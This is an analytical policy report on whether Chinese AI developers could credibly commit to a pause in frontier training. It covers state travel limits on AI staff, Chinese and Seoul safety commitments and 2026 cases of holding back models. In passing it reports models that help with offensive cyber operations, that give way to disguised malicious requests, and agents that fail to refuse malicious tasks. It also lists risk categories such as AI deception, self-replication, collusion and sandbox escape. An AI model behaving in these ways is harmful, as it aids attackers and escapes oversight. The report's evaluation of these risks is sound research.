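The limits are good evidence that the state regards leading AI staff as strategic assets. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that they did not surprise him because American companies offer salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Niusha Shafiabady, who also works on AI in Australia, saw them as an effort to protect the capabilities China already has, not just to catch up.

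The travel limits and the cancelled sale are much weaker evidence that the state directs research. The reported reasons all concern keeping knowledge, companies or people from leaving the country. A government could hold every DeepSeek engineer's passport without trying to influence the size of the company's next model. The comparison with nuclear scientists is limited because the state also assigns nuclear scientists their tasks, while the reports about AI staff cover only travel.

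The travel limits affect company restraint by giving founders more to lose personally if they disobey officials. If officials objected to a pause that a founder had promised, he would have to weigh the company's interests and also whether he, his chief scientist and their children could go abroad. Liang's control of the votes at DeepSeek would not protect him from that pressure. Beijing could also use the pressure to impose a pause, since its list would let it reach the people who run frontier training and tell them to stop.

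### Who could negotiate, inspect, report or leave

A founder on the approval list could attend pause talks in Geneva or San Francisco only if officials agreed. Officials would know about the meeting beforehand and could shape a delegation by approving one researcher's trip and refusing another's. This makes a private deal between companies difficult, but it also helps foreign developers, who could infer from a listed founder's attendance that Beijing had at least not objected to the meeting.

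Video calls don't require exit approval, but they carry other risks. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether oral communication and remote access could count as transferring controlled technology, and a serious discussion about verifying training runs would soon involve how the runs work. Holding the talks in China would create difficulties for the visitors instead. Outlook India reports that the US government warns its citizens that China can impose exit bans without a fair and transparent process.

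Chinese staff would not have to travel to host foreign inspectors, but the inspectors would have to be allowed into China. Order 841 directs immigration officials to enforce entry bans on foreigners named on Beijing's countermeasures or unreliable-entity lists, so an evaluator from a sanctioned organisation might be refused entry. Examining a leading model's weights might also trigger the export rules if the October draft becomes final in its present form.

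Reporting a violation would be harder still. An engineer who discovered that her company was secretly training a model during a pause would need permission to leave China if she were on the list. If she spoke out from abroad, officials could treat her disclosure as a crime against national security, for which Article 4 allows an exit ban of six months to three years after her return. China also widened its definition of espionage in 2023, according to Herald Business, so she might face worse than a travel ban. Any family still in China might need approval to join her. An agreement that relied on insiders to expose cheating would get much less help from staff at Chinese laboratories than from staff at American ones.

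Resigning is less risky, but it accomplishes less in China than it would elsewhere. The reports do not cover what happens to people on the list who quit. Officials choose them for their importance and not only for where they work, so they probably still need approval to travel after changing jobs. A researcher who thought DeepSeek was moving too fast could join Alibaba, but might not be able to join a laboratory in London. Bloomberg points out that engineers with global ambitions may respond by going abroad earlier in their careers. Those who do will leave before they know much about the largest Chinese training runs, which foreign inspectors would most want to ask them about.

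## Safety commitments by Chinese companies and how far they were kept

Outsiders will seldom hear from engineers inside Chinese laboratories, so they rely on the companies' public promises and on what outside testers can check. Chinese companies have signed four sets of safety commitments since 2024. A pause agreement would require far more, but how the companies have treated these modest commitments gives some indication of how they would treat a larger one.

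### Who signed what

The British and South Korean governments announced the first set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories. On 7 February 2025, three days before a follow-up summit in Paris, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI had also signed, which brought the total to 20 companies, three of them Chinese. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the Seoul summit.

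In December 2024 a much larger group of 17 companies signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), CAICT's industry alliance. Some companies are listed under unfamiliar registered names, such as "Beijing DeepQuest AI" for DeepSeek and "Shanghai Xiyu" for MiniMax. Eight of China's ten main developers signed, all except Moonshot and StepFun. ByteDance signed through its cloud unit, Volcano Engine. The other signatories include the state-owned China Mobile, the security company 360 and older AI companies such as SenseTime.

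The alliance's commitments reappeared in revised form at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The new convenor was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities and institutes that represents China in international AI safety discussions. *Special Edition* (2025), by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and promotes AI safety, reports that five companies joined the original 17. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the network equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, none of them a leading developer of general-purpose models.

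Thirteen companies then signed commitments on AI agents in early February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. They signed while the open-source agent OpenClaw was spreading quickly in China, and MIIT issued a warning about it through one of its databases on 5 February. The AIIA had already been working on agents.

| Date | Commitments | Convenor | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
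| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | British and South Korean governments | Zhipu, then MiniMax and 01.AI |
| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments | AIIA | 17, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent |
| July 2025 | China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework | CnAISDA, led by CAICT | The original 17 and 5 more on CAICT's list |
| February 2026 | Agent safety commitments | AIIA | 13 |

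### How voluntary the promises were

The AIIA, which MIIT guides, started in 2017 with leading technology companies and universities as members, and by May 2019 it had drafted a pledge of "self-discipline" for the industry, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). The alliance both collects companies' safety commitments and tests their models. Its secretary-general is also the president of CAICT, according to CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025).

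In announcing the 2025 version, CAICT called the commitments voluntary and, in the same sentence, credited China with actively promoting them among leading companies. At the launch, an official from the planning commission confirmed that the institutions behind CnAISDA had set it up "with the support of the government". "Voluntary" here means that no law requires a company to sign and nobody has published a penalty for breaking the commitments, but officials may still have asked companies to sign.

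Still, Moonshot and StepFun did not sign, and there is no report that either suffered for it. Either the AIIA never invited them or they could decline, and both possibilities make it less likely that the party-state ordered the whole industry to sign.

Companies also have commercial reasons to take part. Singer notes that the alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs may therefore learn early what regulators plan, and perhaps influence it. Because all 17 companies signed the same text, outsiders can't tell from the signatures which companies were worried about their models and which wanted to stay on good terms with MIIT.

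Zhipu's signature at Seoul looks more like the company's own decision, because the request came from foreign governments and almost no other Chinese developer signed. But the decision probably carried little political risk, since Beijing had signed the Bletchley Declaration, an earlier international statement on AI risks, in November 2023 and had often praised it.

### The wording compared

Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, since some of the language is identical. The texts differ most on what happens when a model turns out to be too dangerous. The table compares the clauses of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) with the two Chinese versions, with clause numbers in brackets.

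| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 | Chinese version of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources (VI) | Name a safety leader and set up a team (I) | Unchanged |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (I) | Red-team models before release or update (II) | Unchanged |
| Limits | Set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable (II) | Set "realistic" risk baselines (I) | Unchanged |
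| Crossing a limit | Do not develop or deploy the model if mitigations fail (IV) | No clause | No clause |
| Open-weight release | No clause | Take "appropriate" safety measures (I) | Unchanged |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased weights (preamble) | Protect data, test systems for weaknesses, prepare for incidents (III, IV) | Unchanged |
| Openness | Publish a safety framework; share more with home governments (preamble, VII) | Disclose safety measures, capabilities and limitations (V) | Unchanged |
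| Frontier risks | Covered by the thresholds | Study agents and robots for bias and "uncontrollable elements" (VI) | Assess misuse in high-risk settings; agents and robots no longer named (VI) |
| Cooperation | Work toward sharing information (preamble) | No clause | Join international exchanges on AI safety (VII) |

Red-teaming means having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses before others do. The Chinese text covers red-teaming before a model is released or updated, while the Seoul text also covers it during training. The alliance's priorities for testing large models include their reasoning and their performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. None of these is a severe risk as the Seoul text uses the term, such as help with building a weapon.

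A "baseline" also differs from a threshold, since it usually means a minimum standard that a product should meet. In the Chinese original, companies set baselines that fit their actual needs, so a developer could satisfy the clause by adopting the refusal rate that China's filing standard already recommends. The text includes no steps for a developer to take if a model fails.

Suppose a developer discovers during training that its new model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and its engineers can't fix the problem. If the developer had signed the Seoul commitments and the danger passed its own threshold, it would have promised not to develop or deploy the model. If it had signed only the Chinese commitments, it would have promised to have a safety team, red-team the model before release and tell the public about its risks. After doing so, it could release the model without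 breaking any of the six clauses, though it might break Chinese law.

Singer suggests that the Chinese text has no red lines because Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its crackdown on technology companies. If so, the gap reflects the party-state's preferences at least as much as the companies'. The Seoul text also leaves room for government influence. Signatories are to define their thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", which for Zhipu would mean input from Beijing.

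The Chinese text is stronger on open-weight models, which matters because Chinese developers release so many. Its clause on them is vague, but the Seoul signatories, who had mostly closed models in mind, made no similar commitment.

### No published stopping point

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. All twelve were among the 17 non-Chinese signatories. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, among the companies that have yet to publish.

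Mistral of France, Inflection AI of the United States and a research institute in Abu Dhabi had not published frameworks either. MiniMax and 01.AI had joined only three days before the deadline, but Zhipu had had nine months. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no published framework at Zhipu. It also found none at Alibaba or DeepSeek, which had never promised one.

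No Chinese company in these surveys had published a level of risk at which it would stop training a model or decline to release it. Some may have private limits, and some have held back particular models without citing a limit. But a private limit does little to help a foreign developer decide whether to slow down, because outsiders can't tell when the company has reached it or changed it.

The gap in safety commitments between Chinese and Western companies narrowed in 2026 because Western companies weakened theirs. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a red line. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors did. One reviewer complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute urged Anthropic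 to reverse the changes that version 3.0 of its safety policy made to its pause commitments.

Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, on condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that others can verify. Part of the American companies' restraint therefore depends on Chinese developers that have never published the circumstances in which they would stop. Outsiders could at least see the American retreat by comparing the old text with the new one.

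### The Shanghai laboratory's red and yellow lines

The most detailed Chinese text on when to stop is a risk management framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research and development, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

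In each area the framework sets two limits: a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that marks intolerable risk. Developers can release a model below the yellow line, in the green zone, with routine monitoring. If a model crosses the yellow line, its developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both, so a company may keep developing a model that it withholds from customers.

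The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, derives this from what he calls the 45-degree law, under which safety should ideally improve as fast as capability. On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, that path is a line at 45 degrees, and a developer whose models gain capability faster than safety falls below it.

Researchers tested 18 Chinese and foreign models for a report issued with the framework and found that none had crossed a red line. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) calls this a significant step forward, partly because Chinese researchers had seldom studied deception or weapons risks before, and notes that the researchers used testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute. It also says the Chinese field was still far less mature than the American one.

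Reassuring test results can also go out of date quickly, so a red line protects people only if the developer repeats the tests on every new model. Late in 2025 the laboratory and other Chinese institutions published PACEbench, a test of hacking ability in realistic networks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, none of seven frontier models got past a real defence such as a web application firewall, and the researchers concluded that current models posed no significant threat. By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers.

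The laboratory offers its framework to developers as a non-binding guideline. It could gain force through the state if TC260's working group on AI safety, which Zhou has chaired since March 2026, wrote the red lines into a national standard.

### The July 2025 disclosures and the dispute over DeepSeek

From March 2025 CAICT asked the signatories how they were keeping their commitments, and in July it published on a website 43 short descriptions of common practices across the six commitments. Concordia AI called them "relatively generic" and said they gave no detailed insight into any one company's work. They show that the companies answered CAICT, but not, for instance, how many people work on safety at Tencent or whether DeepSeek has ever delayed a release because of a test.

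Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek stood by its commitments. The *AI Frontiers* article, which Singer co-wrote, stated that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments that summer. If so, China's most closely watched developer had backed away from its promises after seven months. In a published comment, a reader called the article highly misleading, arguing that the supposed second round was only the alliance's plan for follow-up work, that no company had yet signed it, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.

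The July text is more than a work plan, since it contains seven commitments in the same form as the earlier six, two of them new or revised. It remains unclear whether DeepSeek accepts the additions on high-risk misuse and international cooperation. CAICT's announcement names no signatories. Concordia AI describes five newcomers joining the original 17 companies, which include DeepSeek, but *AI Frontiers* does not identify the companies that signed again. DeepSeek's disclosure is also limited evidence, because the published summaries are too general to show what any single company did.

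The same article contains a less disputed criticism: no Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. METR's lists bear that out.

### CAICT's tests of fifteen models

In July 2025 CAICT released safety ratings for 15 open-source models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, lists nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two DeepSeek models. All three companies had signed the AIIA commitments seven months earlier.

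The tests concerned computer code. CAICT had the models write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain what a piece of code does. It checked whether they made mistakes and whether they would help an attacker. One model received the best rating, "controllable", three were low risk, nine medium and two high. The full results, which CAICT published in November, include these figures:

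- People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- Of the models' outputs, 9.5% could do real harm without any changes.
- The models rejected fewer than 40% of more advanced attacks, in which the tester disguises or manipulates the request.
- They resisted malicious requests to rewrite code 53.7% of the time.

China's filing standard, by contrast, requires models to refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions. The comparison is rough, because CAICT's testers were trying to trick the models and a coding model may never go through filing. Still, it is consistent with developers working hardest on the answers that decide whether they are allowed to launch a chatbot.

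These results are among the best evidence of whether Chinese companies kept their commitments, and they come from a body with no obvious reason to embarrass those companies. They don't settle whether the companies red-teamed models before release, as they promised. A developer might have tested a model, found the weakness and released it anyway, which the commitments allow. CAICT also anonymises most of its results, so customers can't tell which company built the two high-risk models. Ding thinks the alliance helps CAICT persuade companies to take part. Anonymity may well help too, since a company that expected to see its name beside a bad rating could stay away.

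In February 2026 CAICT expanded its benchmark to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. The first-quarter results covered agents running on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse to carry out a malicious task. These results are the closest thing to a check on the agent commitments, but CAICT published them too soon after the signing to show whether the commitments had changed anything.

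In its November 2025 report, CAICT ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority, judging it very severe but unlikely soon, and recommended long-term monitoring. Companies that follow CAICT's assessment would have little reason to set a limit on training because of this risk.

### Outside grades and monitoring

For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine developers across 37 indicators, drawing on public documents and a questionnaire, with a cutoff of 3 June. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, then graded each company in the areas they knew. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

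| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Zhipu | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment and on preparing for extreme dangers. Zhipu and Alibaba did best on current harms, with a C-, close to OpenAI's C. The small declines between editions may partly reflect changes in method, because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

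The index relies mostly on what companies choose to publish, so it measures openness as well as conduct. Chinese developers report more to regulators than to the public, and the institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation. Zhipu returned the questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The index may therefore understate what Chinese companies do in private, but it is a fair test of the promise of transparency that all three made in December 2024.

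In the reviewers' comments on each of the three companies, the institute wrote that the company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". It called a strategy for highly advanced AI that relies entirely on government guidance "complete passivity". There were exceptions. Zhipu had built some safety research into its products and had measures against threats from models it used internally, and Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

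Concordia AI's monitoring platform, launched in late 2025, gives each model a risk index in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, where a higher number means more risk. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest index reached by any model rose over the previous year by 31% in cyberattacks, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families stayed low throughout. In cyberattacks, the indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell, which suggests that their developers had improved their safeguards.

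The platform's later updates were less encouraging. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after the launch of a second version, risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Both updates cover frontier models in general, so they don't establish whether Chinese companies followed the same trends. Concordia AI co-wrote the Shanghai framework and works closely with Chinese institutions, but it has published findings unflattering to Chinese developers.

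Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account by visitors to the World AI Conference, also found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter and not as a research priority of their own. Several people at the conference blamed American chip restrictions, which they said leave laboratories with fewer resources for testing. That is plausible for large batteries of tests, which use the same scarce chips as training and customer services. It explains less about the missing safety frameworks, because writing one takes staff time but hardly any computing power.

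## Cases of Chinese companies holding back, and who decided

In 2026 several Chinese developers delayed a release, limited what a model would do or put off a deal. Each case has four possible causes: the company's own judgment, an instruction from the state, a shortage of chips, or profit. The evidence often favours one but seldom rules out the rest.

### Zhipu delays the weights of GLM-5.3

Zhipu is the clearest case of a Chinese company citing safety as a reason to hold back a model. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its controls, while selected security partners could use it in controlled environments.

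In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, it scored 54.4. That was well behind the two American models, at 78.0 and 76.5, but more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4. Zhipu writes that this ability "developed faster than we expected". Some of it was intended, since Axios reports that the company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise on cyber tasks.

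The evidence suggests that Zhipu delayed the model on its own judgment, partly for publicity. It gave a specific reason, and no published rule required the delay. A chip shortage can't explain it, because the model was finished. Profit may have played a part, since the announcement advertised GLM-5.3's abilities, and on the same day Zhipu launched a site listing more than 2,400 security flaws that it says its models have found.

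State influence is harder to rule out. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites an early July Reuters report that officials had met AI companies to discuss limits on exporting advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. The day before Zhipu's announcement, Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) described an emerging policy under which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China. Zhipu's staged release fits that policy well. The company may have been anticipating what officials wanted, or the company and officials may have been responding to the same risk.

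The two-week delay was also short. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Zhipu acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modify GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. The weights are now on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, whose counter showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. The delay gave defenders a small head start but did not slow Zhipu's development of the model. Zhipu could have slowed the development of its hacking ability by stopping training for it.

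A short search of eleven queries found no case in which a Chinese company slowed or stopped training for safety reasons and said so. None of the queries targeted training pauses, so such cases may exist. A company could also have paused without disclosing it.

### Weights that several companies held back

In early April 2026 several companies seemed to stop publishing weights at the same time. AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) lists six unreleased models from MiniMax, Zhipu, Alibaba and Xiaomi, the phone maker behind the MiMo models. The companies reportedly made similar statements, saying the models needed more work and would come out later. The article suggests pressure from regulators, a shared commercial conclusion or coordination between the companies, but it cites no source for any of these explanations, so it is useful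 only as a lead.

The delays at four competitors in the same month are weaker evidence of a ministry's instruction than they seem. Alibaba's decision came months before the others, since its top Qwen models had been closed since late 2025, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Challenges Google for Third Place*. Any general halt also didn't last. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, wrote in August that open releases had kept coming despite more than a year of predictions that Beijing would end them.

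Profit explains the April delays best. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can sell that model, so waiting a few weeks keeps paying customers on the developer's own service. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that in May, Moonshot technicians said their research team preferred open models because of what it could build with them, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones. There is no comparable evidence that officials ordered the April delays, though they could have done so privately.

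Since 16 October the state has been a much more plausible cause of delayed releases, because companies must register exports of the technologies in the commerce ministry's draft catalogue. Registration could now explain a delay of a few weeks. The requirement also covers exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue.

The draft would go further for models like GLM-5.3. According to a summary by Alex Colville, an analyst at an Australian think tank, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, it would ban the export of AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from sandboxes (isolated test environments) or copying itself. Systems that find and exploit holes in code would need a licence. The ban would not apply to technology already in the public domain, which could give a company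 a reason to publish early. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) points out that GLM-5.3 was already available to download when the ministry proposed these limits.

Even a clear state order would not show the motive behind it. DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech at the World AI Conference leaves open whether Beijing's interest in restricting models came from worry about AI safety or from fear of losing know-how. The difference would matter to foreign developers, because a government worried about losing know-how might keep a dangerous model at home and go on improving it.

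### Moonshot's limits on help with hacking

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. In the meantime the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations, according to Callahan's *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (2026). Four days later Moonshot released the weights anyway, though under a restrictive licence, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

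By the end of October Moonshot had curbed Kimi's help with cyber offence to some extent, according to Concordia AI. It had several possible reasons. The institutes' findings had embarrassed it, and it had customers in the United States to keep. The CAC had reportedly investigated it in September over leaked data, and the draft export ban on strong hacking models had appeared about two weeks earlier. A chip shortage is an unlikely reason, since refusing a request saves hardly any computing power. The evidence is too thin to choose among the others.

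If Moonshot refuses hacking requests only on its own service, the limits do not affect the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

### Tencent blames chips

On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that new American limits on renting advanced chips abroad would probably slow the company's next model. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* reports that Tencent expected little effect on its cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and can use Chinese chips for that. The difficulty is in training new models, and HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* reports that the next generation of Hunyuan may take longer to develop.

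The spending figures support Lau's explanation. Tencent's capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, nearly as much as the 84.7 billion in the first half of the year. A company that wanted to slow down would be unlikely to raise its spending so fast. ServerNews' *Tencent*, a Russian account of the call, adds that Oracle, the American software and cloud company, had reportedly agreed in October to rent Tencent 100,000 chips but withdrew in November.

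Other companies seem to have similar trouble. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg programme on which Wei Sun of the research firm Counterpoint said that American chip curbs were delaying Chinese model development. Alibaba has said it will train its next model on Chinese chips, and reporting cited on the programme attributed a delay in Zhipu's next release to the latest restrictions. When companies with different finances all slow down just after a rule cuts their supply, the rule is the most likely cause.

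There is some reason to doubt Tencent's chip explanation. In August 2025, according to ServerNews, the company said it had enough chips for several years of training. Its plans may have grown since then, or it may have been reassuring investors. Chips are also a convenient excuse for a company whose revenue has just missed forecasts, and a Chinese company runs little risk at home by complaining about American rules. Outsiders never had a release date for the next model, so they can't measure the delay.

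Beijing is partly responsible for the chip shortage. The Decoder's *Tencent plans to ramp up AI spending* (2026) reported in May that China had recently required companies to buy Chinese AI hardware. Tencent might therefore have trained its next model faster if either government had changed its policy. But neither the American rule nor the Chinese one was meant to get Tencent to hold back, and the company intends to train the model as soon as it can.

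### A safety department and a suspended deal

No one has reported ByteDance holding anything back, but its new AI safety department could one day advise it to. ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, announced the department, Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, in an internal email in October. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that its head, Yan Lin, answers directly to Seed's chief, Wu Yonghui. The department will set rules for how models behave, build safety tests and work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Seed opened ten research positions, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). It also promised the team computing power comparable to that of its frontier model teams, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*.

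The October department followed a separate one for AI data and safety, which ByteDance reportedly created at the top level of the company in August, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). Commercial judgment is the best-supported motive for the October department, since Seed's staff reportedly think safety determines whether customers can use agents at scale. The state may also have encouraged it. The CAC had warned of loss of control and biological risks in September, according to Concordia AI, and state-linked newspapers reported on the internal email. A chip shortage is not a plausible motive, because the department will use scarce chips rather than save them.

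The department's power to restrain anything depends on Wu, who is also responsible for building the models. If he postpones a launch on Yan's advice and ByteDance announces the delay, that would show the department had made a difference. Keeping the promise of computing power would also be a real sacrifice while chips are short, but only ByteDance can see whether it is doing so.

In July, DeepSeek told some prospective investors that it was suspending its second funding round, days after posts attributing remarks to Liang Wenfeng spread online. Its first round had closed in June. Fan and Li (2026), writing for Bloomberg in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, attribute the suspension partly to Liang's frustration at the posts, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript behind the posts. Chinese media reported that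 in it he discussed reliance on Nvidia chips and China's continuing lag behind the US in AI.

If the transcript is genuine, officials had reason to dislike it, since Beijing was telling companies to buy Chinese chips. The state could also have had a more general reason to intervene, because officials who met AI companies by early July had discussed restricting funding for start-ups, according to RANE. But nobody has reported an instruction to DeepSeek, and the explanation from people close to the deal suggests that the founder made the decision himself. The pause went against DeepSeek's financial interest and its need for chips, as it wanted the money for more computing capacity. The round later closed at 105.5 billion yuan, more than ten times the minimum in July. There is no sign that the pause slowed work on any model.

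### Against Beijing's wishes

The best evidence that Chinese companies can hold back independently would be a developer that slowed down after officials had urged it to press ahead. The same short search found no such cases. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because officials usually give such advice in private and a company would gain little from publicising its refusal.

Companies have gone against official preferences to move faster. DeepSeek, for instance, reportedly went back to Nvidia chips to train its R2 model after officials encouraged it to use Huawei's. Smuggling may be a larger example. A researcher cited by EconoTimes estimated that about a third of China's domestic AI computing capacity consists of chips brought in by circumventing the rules. The estimate is uncertain, and those purchases break American law more directly than Chinese policy. Manus also opposed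 the state in a dispute over who would own the company, but it lost.

No company is known to have trained a model that Beijing told it not to train. Beijing has never published a limit on training, so companies have had none to defy. Because the state also wants stronger models, a developer that trains as fast as it can would behave the same way whether it was obeying officials or ignoring them, and only a conflict over training could show which it was doing.

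### What outsiders can answer

The first two columns of answers below cover the company's motive and its independence from Beijing. The third covers whether outsiders could check a promise to continue the same restraint.

| Case | Would it have happened without the state? | Could it continue if Beijing objected? | Could outsiders check a promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 weights | Probably | Unknown | Yes for the weights, no for internal use |
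| Weights held back in April | Probably, for profit | Unknown | Yes |
| Moonshot's limits on hacking help | Unknown | Unknown | Partly, by testing the service |
| Tencent's slower next model | Probably; American rules were the main cause | Not a choice | No |
| ByteDance's safety department | Probably | Unknown | Only its hiring and publications |
| DeepSeek's suspended round | Probably | Unknown | Largely, from company registers |

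Beijing has not publicly objected to any of these decisions, so the middle column is empty. An objection would be most informative where a company's restraint hurt the state's interests, and none of these decisions hurt them much. A two-week delay in releasing weights or a chatbot that refuses to write malware may even suit the state.

### Why the same delay has many possible causes

When a company delays a model, outsiders usually see only a missing release and a short statement. The company's schedule, chip allocation, test results and conversations with officials are private. A company may announce that the model needs more work whether it is short of chips, wants to sell exclusive access, has received a quiet instruction or has found a dangerous ability, and the statement could be true in every case.

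An announcement of "more testing" therefore only slightly raises the chance that a company delayed for safety. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks a delay has a 50% chance of being caused by a chip shortage, 25% by profit, 15% by state instruction and 10% by the company's own safety judgment. Suppose also that a company would announce "more testing" 40% of the time if it lacked chips, 60% if profit or the state were the cause, and 90% if it were worried about safety. Companies would then make this announcement for 53 of every 100 delays, and safety would be the real reason for 9 of those 53. The announcement would raise the chance of a real safety motive from 10% to about 17%.

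Actions that would hurt a company with another motive are stronger evidence of a safety motive. If a developer also stopped its own researchers from using the model, few outsiders would suspect that it was only protecting revenue. If half of the companies with a safety motive would do this and only 5% of the others would, the chance of a safety motive would rise from 10% to about 53%. Zhipu's publication of its cyber scores is weaker evidence, because high scores also attract customers. A restriction on internal use would convince only people who could verify it.

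A company's restraint can also have several causes at once. A company with too few chips to train its next model gives up little by promising not to train it, so the shortage may make it easier to become cautious in good faith. Officials may then praise the decision, and competitors may copy it.

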